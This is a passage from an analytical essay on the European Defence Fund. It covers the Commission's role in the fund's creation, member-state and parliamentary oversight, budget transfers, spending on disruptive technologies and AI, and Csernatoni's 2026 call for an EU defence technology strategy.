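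The officials gave Haroche political reasons for Juncker's interest. Defence would show that the Commission could deal with serious matters, it was popular with voters, and it might unite eastern and western governments that were quarrelling over economic issues. Russia's annexation of Crimea, the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election then made it easier to win support for the idea.

Other scholars also put the Commission at the centre. Csernatoni, citing Calle Håkansson, calls it a political entrepreneur, and *Half-hearted or pragmatic?* attributes much of the change to the Commission's skill in reinterpreting old rules and exploiting gaps in them. All of them agree that the Commission pushed hard, so the disagreement is only about how much the companies added.

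Haroche's account doesn't rule them out. Bieńkowska had chaired the defence research group, and her office proposed the fund about four months after the group reported. She had spent the previous year hearing the chief executives of Europe's largest arms companies make the case for EU money. Officials who describe a policy as their own idea may also forget where they first heard it, or prefer not to mention it.

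Seats on both the 2003 and 2015 groups, however, didn't protect the British company BAE Systems once governments had decided which companies counted as European. After Brexit, its EU subsidiaries can receive EDF money only under the guarantees that apply to foreign-owned companies, even though the British government lobbied to keep British companies from being shut out.

The evidence supports a more modest claim than Csernatoni makes in her boldest passages. Arms companies had regular access to the officials working out what the EU might fund, and groups without a commercial interest mostly did not. It has not been proven that the programmes would have looked very different without that access.

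### The governments' vote

Csernatoni acknowledges that member states kept some control over the money through a committee of their representatives, which she admits is hard to reconcile with a shift of power to the Commission. Haroche traces this control to a compromise between governments and the Commission when the EDIDP was negotiated. France wanted a board of national defence officials to write each annual work programme and approve it unanimously, but the Commission's lawyers said this was incompatible with EU rules. Under the compromise, the Commission drafts the programme but can adopt it only with the explicit support of a qualified majority, meaning enough governments to represent most of the EU's population. The committee also gives its opinion on the projects the Commission selects.

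This was new to defence ministries. In the first meetings on the EDIDP, some national representatives asked when the Commission's officials would leave the room.

The EDF has kept a committee of this kind. According to the European Commission's *Interim Evaluation of the European Defence Fund* (2025), the committee's members prepare the work programmes and vote on them, and national experts help write the individual topics. Brehon (2025), in *European support to the defence industry*, calls the committee's role "decisive" on military questions and suspects that it helps explain why organisations from almost every member state have led projects. The largest companies would hardly have spread the leadership so widely if they had set the agenda alone. But two of them, Thales and Airbus Defence, coordinate a quarter of the projects worth more than €20 million.

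The committee seriously weakens the claim that the Commission and the industry set the agenda between them. It weakens Csernatoni's complaint about democracy much less, because its members are government officials and no parliament has a vote there. Defence ministries are often close to their national arms companies, so a company that fails to persuade officials in Brussels can lobby its own government. She could have made this argument herself if she had written more about governments.

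### Scrutiny since 2021

Csernatoni's description of closed groups was already a little out of date when she published it. On 30 April 2021 the Commission had set up an expert group on its space, defence and aeronautics programmes. The Commission says the group's defence section has around 60 members, including companies, research organisations and NGOs. Its paper on the EDF is public, whereas Csernatoni found little information on the proceedings of the 2003 group.

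NGOs therefore have seats now, but the evaluation doesn't give the number, and the term "NGO" covers everything from peace campaigners to policy institutes. The number matters because a body of sixty members with three NGOs would be very different from one with twenty.

The Commission's list of the people it consulted for the evaluation supports Csernatoni more clearly. Of six workshops, three were for governments, two for organisations that had received money and one for academics and think tanks. The Commission invited comments from the public and addressed the final report to Parliament, but the list includes no workshop for MEPs or national parliaments. They don't appear to have had the role in producing the evaluation that she had recommended.

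Parliament does have real powers over the fund. It passes the law together with the governments and helps set the budget. The EDF also met opposition in Parliament. Some MEPs on the left argued during the EDIDP negotiations that the Commission was using industrial policy law for a strategic aim, and in April 2019 Parliament approved the plan for the EDF by 328 votes to 231, as Haroche (2019) reports in *EU defence policy is becoming increasingly supranational*. But that vote came at the start of a seven-year programme, and MEPs have no vote on the annual decisions about what to fund.

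The latest evidence on oversight comes from *EU defence policy in the spotlight*, a review that the European Court of Auditors adopted in July 2026. The auditors report that their mandate does not cover all the bodies and instruments involved in EU defence policy, and that this limits their work as the EU's external auditor. The gap concerns money outside the EU budget, such as the European Peace Facility, through which governments have financed military aid to Ukraine. Parliament has no formal oversight of that facility either. The auditors can audit the EDF, because their mandate covers EU funds.

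This complicates Csernatoni's worry that defence was moving to EU institutions faster than democratic control could follow. At EU level, the spending with the weakest scrutiny is what governments manage jointly outside the common budget. Bringing defence research into the common budget gave the auditors and Parliament a say they would not otherwise have had.

The auditors mapped several kinds of EU defence funding by country but had to leave out the EDF because the figures are not public. A member of a national parliament therefore can't simply look up how much the country's companies have received from the fund. The department that runs the EDF had 286 staff in January 2026, up from 209 in 2023, but it now also manages several other defence programmes, so it will probably still need outside expertise.

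The auditors also warn that classification can stop them from publishing concrete examples even when they have seen the evidence. Csernatoni lists secrecy among the reasons for poor scrutiny, but her remedies focus on expertise and participation. MEPs with better technical advice would still need permission to read classified files.

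## The European Defence Fund's record and Csernatoni's 2026 assessment

In August 2021, Csernatoni doubted that the EDF would support enough high-risk research. According to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission had selected 281 projects by April 2026. Few of them can have had time to produce a finished technology, so the Commission's choice of projects is still the best evidence of whether her doubt was justified.

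### The interim evaluation

The European Commission published its interim evaluation of the fund in June 2025. It covers 30 June 2021 to 31 July 2024, with some figures from early 2025. Officials collected the views of about 330 entities through roughly 100 questionnaires, 35 position papers and 20 meetings and workshops.

The fund has been good at bringing organisations together. The calls of 2021 to 2023 led to 162 projects, with 1,366 participants from Norway and every member state except Malta. The average project has 19 participants from eight countries, well above the legal minimum of three. Small and medium-sized companies make up 43 per cent of the participants and receive about 20 per cent of the money. In 15 member states, organisations received at least as much from the fund's first year as their government spent on defence research and development in 2021.

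The Commission also estimates that joint European spending on defence research and technology more than doubled, from about €250 million in 2022 to €580 million in 2025. About €300 million of the 2025 total is EDF money, so joint spending outside the fund grew only from €250 million to €280 million. The EDF doesn't seem to have displaced other cooperation, but governments have added little extra money of their own.

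No EDF project had finished when the Commission wrote the evaluation, and the earliest had started only in 2023. The regulation lists indicators for measuring the fund but gives them no starting values or targets, so officials mostly compared the EDF with its trial programmes or with its own first year. They asked participants about patents but got no answers. They also relied heavily on the opinions of governments and grant recipients, who had good reasons to like the programme. In a survey, some organisations without EDF money complained, for instance, that the fund is less relevant to companies that mass-produce established products such as ammunition.

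In the report that accompanied the evaluation, the European Commission wrote that the EDF "will prove successful if the Member States procure the capabilities" it helps to develop. The European Patrol Corvette, a medium-sized warship, is doing well by this standard. France, Italy, Spain and Greece have formally expressed interest in buying it, and the Commission expects contracts for at least ten ships. But the standard favours products that navies already know they want. A risky research project could be worth the money even if it led to no purchases.

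Even popular development projects have trouble funding the share of the cost that the EU doesn't cover. Some still lacked full co-financing several years after they began, partly because ministries couldn't agree on who would have the right to use the results.

### How the budget came to €7.3 billion

The European Defence Fund began with €7.953 billion, after governments cut the Commission's original proposal. EU lawmakers and the Commission then moved money in and out of the fund.

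| Change | Amount | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Original budget | €7,953 million | Joint defence research and development |
| To IRIS² | −€400 million | Secure satellite communications |
| To ASAP | −€260 million | Ammunition production |
| To EDIRPA | −€10 million | Joint purchases of weapons |
| To EDIP | −€1,500 million | A broader defence industry programme for 2026–2027 |
| From the STEP initiative | +€1,500 million | Critical technologies, including digital technology and biotechnology |
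| Result | about €7,283 million | |

The fund lost €2.17 billion and gained €1.5 billion from STEP, a net cut of about 8 per cent. Most of the €2.17 billion went to programmes for producing or buying equipment, which had become more urgent after Russia invaded Ukraine. Without the STEP money, the EDF would have had less than €5.8 billion for long-term research and development.

### Disruptive technologies and AI

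In its work programmes for 2021 to 2025, the European Commission set aside €226.1 million for disruptive technologies, or 4.2 per cent of the total. Ground combat received €572.4 million and air combat €545.8 million.

The Commission spent about €12 million more than the legal minimum, although the quota allowed it to spend up to about €429 million. The pattern continued in the 2024 calls, where disruptive technologies received €45 million of the €910 million awarded, about 5 per cent. So far the Commission has treated the minimum almost as a target, but the quota applies to the whole seven years, so it could still spend more in the last two.

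A shortage of applicants doesn't explain this, because the calls for disruptive technologies and the open calls for small companies were the most competitive in the fund. Some of the proposals may have been poor, though. The label "disruptive" is also an unreliable guide to risk, since officials apply it even to technologies for MARTE, a project for a new main battle tank.

The European Commission selected 57 of the 410 proposals submitted to the 2025 calls. According to its *EDF 2025 Call Results*, these projects will receive €1.007 billion, with €675 million for development and €332 million for research. The Commission selected two more projects, on medical countermeasures, in a separate decision. The 57 projects include AETHER, which is to design and demonstrate a stealthy, long-endurance drone, and FAMOUS3, the third round of funding for a family of armoured vehicles.

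Close to €27 million from the 2025 calls goes to a "technological challenge" on AI systems that people can talk to in ordinary language without exposing private data. In such a challenge, several teams work on the same task and a separate group tests their systems under common conditions. These systems would be useful to armed forces because staff officers can't paste classified reports into a commercial chatbot. But the budget is far too small to build a rival to the largest commercial models, and teams may well start from models trained by others.

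The clearest example of AI in use comes from the earlier EDIDP. The European Commission reports that Ukrainian forces use surveillance and threat-recognition software from the programme's AI4DEF project. They also use the ground robot from the iMUGS project to clear minefields, evacuate casualties and carry supplies. The robot existed before the project, which paid for work on its autonomy, so its use in Ukraine doesn't show how much the EU's contribution improved it.

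### Ethics screening and autonomous weapons

Applicants for EDF grants assess the ethical issues in their own proposals, and Commission officials make an initial check. If either finds an issue, proposals good enough for the funding or reserve list go to ethics screening. Those with serious or complex issues then get a fuller assessment.

The European Commission counted 142 screenings and six assessments for the 2021 to 2023 calls. Six is a low number for a fund that pays for drones, missile interceptors and combat vehicles, but it could mean that reviewers were lenient or that most proposals raised only routine questions.

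The regulation bars the fund from financing lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over decisions to select and attack targets in strikes against people. The fund may still pay for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The wording allows a good deal of autonomy. A drone that finds and tracks a soldier could qualify for funding if a person can meaningfully control the decision to fire, and an interceptor that destroys incoming missiles by itself falls outside the ban because it doesn't strike people.

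### EU defence money since 2022

The EDF is now a small part of the EU's defence effort. Before 2021, the EU allocated €590 million to defence, all through the two trial programmes. For 2021–2027, the European Court of Auditors counts €11.3 billion in defence-related programmes. This total includes the budgets of the EDF, ASAP, EDIRPA and EDIP, plus €1.7 billion for military mobility, which funds transport links that can carry troops and heavy equipment.

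Governments and the Commission have redirected an estimated €20.6 billion more from other EU funds. Member states moved €11.9 billion of regional development money to the defence industry, military mobility, civil preparedness and skills. Poland got permission to redirect nearly €6 billion of its pandemic recovery money.

The largest instrument is Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which offers governments up to €150 billion in loans. The Commission borrows the money on the capital markets, and member states have up to 45 years to repay it. Borrowers must follow rules on joint purchasing and on where components come from. Adding the three amounts together would be misleading, because governments must pay back the loans and the redirected money was already in EU funds. Even so, SAFE alone could provide about twenty times the EDF's budget.

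National budgets are larger still. Member states' combined defence spending rose from €262 billion in 2022 to €418 billion in 2025.

In 2021 Csernatoni worried that the EU had too little money for its ambitions. It now has much more, mostly for buying and producing equipment, which could help European technology if governments buy European products. But between Russia's invasion of Ukraine and June 2023, according to figures the auditors cite, 78 per cent of member states' defence acquisitions came from outside the EU, including 63 per cent from the United States. Governments wanted equipment quickly, and European manufacturers had long waiting times. SAFE's rules on components are meant to change this, though the auditors warn that strict rules could delay purchases and make them more expensive.

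### Faster innovation and the plan for 2028

The EDF is slow by design. The European Commission publishes a call in one year, chooses the projects in the next and usually signs the grants by the end of that year. But Ukrainian drone makers change their products in response to constant reports from soldiers at the front. The Commission admitted in its 2025 report that the EU was missing an opportunity to learn from them.

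In November 2025 the Commission published the EU Defence Industry Transformation Roadmap, subtitled "Unleashing Disruptive Innovation for Defence Readiness". The roadmap proposed giving the EU's Defence Innovation Office in Kyiv a stronger role and following new military technology more closely. It also promoted BraveTech EU, in which Ukrainian and EU companies develop and test equipment together. The same month, Parliament and the governments agreed that Ukrainian companies could receive EDF money once an association agreement took effect. The Commission already lists Ukrainian participants among the winners of the 2025 calls.

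This should make some projects faster, but not necessarily riskier. A cheap drone that a company improves every few weeks may be what an army needs without being a radical invention, while work on quantum sensors may need a decade of funding. The Commission wants the EDF to remain a long-term programme and leaves emergencies to other instruments.

That division could become harder to maintain from 2028. In July 2025 the Commission proposed folding the EDF, ASAP, EDIRPA and part of EDIP into a European Competitiveness Fund. The proposed 2028–2034 budget would give it €234 billion, including about €125 billion for resilience and security, the defence industry and space. The European Court of Auditors notes that the Commission gave no breakdown of the €125 billion, so the amount for defence research is unknown. In July 2026 the fund was still a proposal, and its size depended on negotiations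 over the whole EU budget.

A single fund could support a product from research through production to joint purchase, which would help with the EDF's weak link to procurement. The danger is that long-term research would compete with production for the same budget. The transfers out of the EDF since 2022 suggest that research could easily lose funding to production during a war. The proposal includes a specific programme for defence research and innovation, but its value will depend on how much money lawmakers reserve for it.

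### What Csernatoni argued in June 2026

Csernatoni (2026) argued in *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech*, published on 23 June, that the EU was paying for military technology without explaining what it was for. She wanted the EU to state which conflicts it was preparing for, what military effects it wanted and which political limits it would keep.

Csernatoni's examples are the EU's flagship projects on drones, the eastern border, missile defence and satellites. More than 15 projects from the EDF's 2025 calls support them. She thinks the flagships are necessary but don't amount to a theory of European defence: "A shield is a posture, not a strategy." A line of sensors and interceptors might help Europe absorb an attack, but it doesn't give commanders a plan for taking the initiative afterwards.

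This criticism is too harsh if Csernatoni means that the EU doesn't know what equipment it lacks. In 2023 the EDA and the member states agreed on 22 priorities, including air-to-air refuelling and low-cost drones. But the European Court of Auditors supports her larger point. NATO starts with common goals and scenarios and works out which forces each ally should provide. The EU has no full planning process of this kind except for its missions abroad, and mostly collects the needs that governments identify for themselves. Officials are working on a new process but had not formalised it by July 2026.

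Csernatoni calls dependence on foreign suppliers the harder issue. She cites estimates that the EU imports around 80 per cent of its digital infrastructure and that a large majority of the foundational AI models used there are non-European. European armed forces often depend on American platforms and GPS-enabled systems. A supplier could impose conditions or change access in a crisis, even if its government is formally an ally.

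The 80 per cent figure is at best a rough guide, since an imported office network matters much less to an army than an imported navigation signal. The EDF also pays for some replacements for imported technology, including receivers for Galileo, Europe's own satellite navigation system, and technology for detecting missile launches from space. Csernatoni asks the EU to identify where it needs its own computing power and AI models and where it can rely on trusted partners, rather than make everything itself. Her goal is "leverage", by which she means that Europe can keep operating and making decisions when a supplier becomes unreliable.

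That is a clear improvement on her 2021 account of technological sovereignty, because officials could test it system by system, much as they could with the Fraunhofer definition.

Csernatoni also complains that the EU protects fundamental rights when it regulates civilian AI but accelerates military innovation in defence, even though the same general-purpose model can draft office memos and help choose targets. She wants "strategic conversion", a responsible way to move technology in both directions between civilian and military use. This comes close to addressing the AI Act's military exclusion, which her August 2021 article left out.

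The EU treaties partly explain the two logics, so a strategy document can't simply merge them. EU military funding also has some limits of its own, such as the EDF's ethics rules. Conversion already happens on a modest scale. The fund runs calls for spin-ins from civilian EU research, and since 2024 the European Innovation Council, which supports new technology from the civilian side, has accepted proposals that build on PADR and EDF results. Csernatoni wants more of this but warns against turning "every start-up, lab, and data space into a defense asset". She doesn't say where the EU should draw the line.

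Her idea of accountability has also changed. In December 2021 she asked who chose the research topics and whether parliaments could check them. By 2026 she was asking who would answer for decisions made at machine speed, and she warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice too readily. The 2026 commentary, which is short, doesn't mention parliaments or lobbying by arms companies. Her older question still matters, because whoever writes the requirements for a military AI system helps decide how much room it leaves for human judgement.

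### The sceptics and the missing strategy

Csernatoni reports two objections from national governments. Several distrust defence projects led by the Commission and insist that decisions about military equipment belong to member states and NATO. Others ask whether the EU needs another strategy when it could carry out the ones it has.

The objection about NATO has some merit. Twenty-three of the 27 member states belong to the alliance, which already plans for the kind of war that most worries them. If the EU wrote a rival plan, their armed forces might have to work to two sets of priorities. But NATO's plans don't determine how the Commission should divide a research budget or which AI models Europe should be able to run independently. Csernatoni's call for a strategy makes most sense when limited to those industrial and technological choices, as it is in parts of her commentary. She replies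 to the sceptics that their doubts point to a real danger, that the EU might "unleash disruptive innovation" before it has decided what kind of power it wants to be. That explains why she wants a strategy, but it doesn't answer governments that would rather make the decision themselves.

The European security strategy Csernatoni was waiting for is late. In January 2026 a Commission spokesman promised it within six months, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission gives itself six months to present a new global security* (2026). By July the date had moved to the third quarter, according to Tóthová's *New European security strategy* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen backed a European Security Council of EU leaders and those of Britain, Norway, Ukraine and Canada, and proposed a system for coordinating responses to hybrid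 incidents, according to The Straits Times' *EU's von der Leyen backs European Security Council and 'playbook' against sabotage* (2026). Neither idea is a substitute for the strategy, which does not appear to have come out by late November.

Disclosures by officials and analysts suggest that the strategy will cover part of Csernatoni's list. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), says that a revised threat analysis with input from national intelligence services will guide it. That analysis could help answer her question about which conflicts Europe expects, although governments may keep the details secret. The Polish think tank OSW (2026) expected the strategy to combine industrial, technological and trade tools against Russian aggression and economic coercion by China and the United States, so it will probably address dependence on foreign suppliers. But OSW also expected a short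 document, which would leave little room to specify the AI models and computing power that Europe needs to control.
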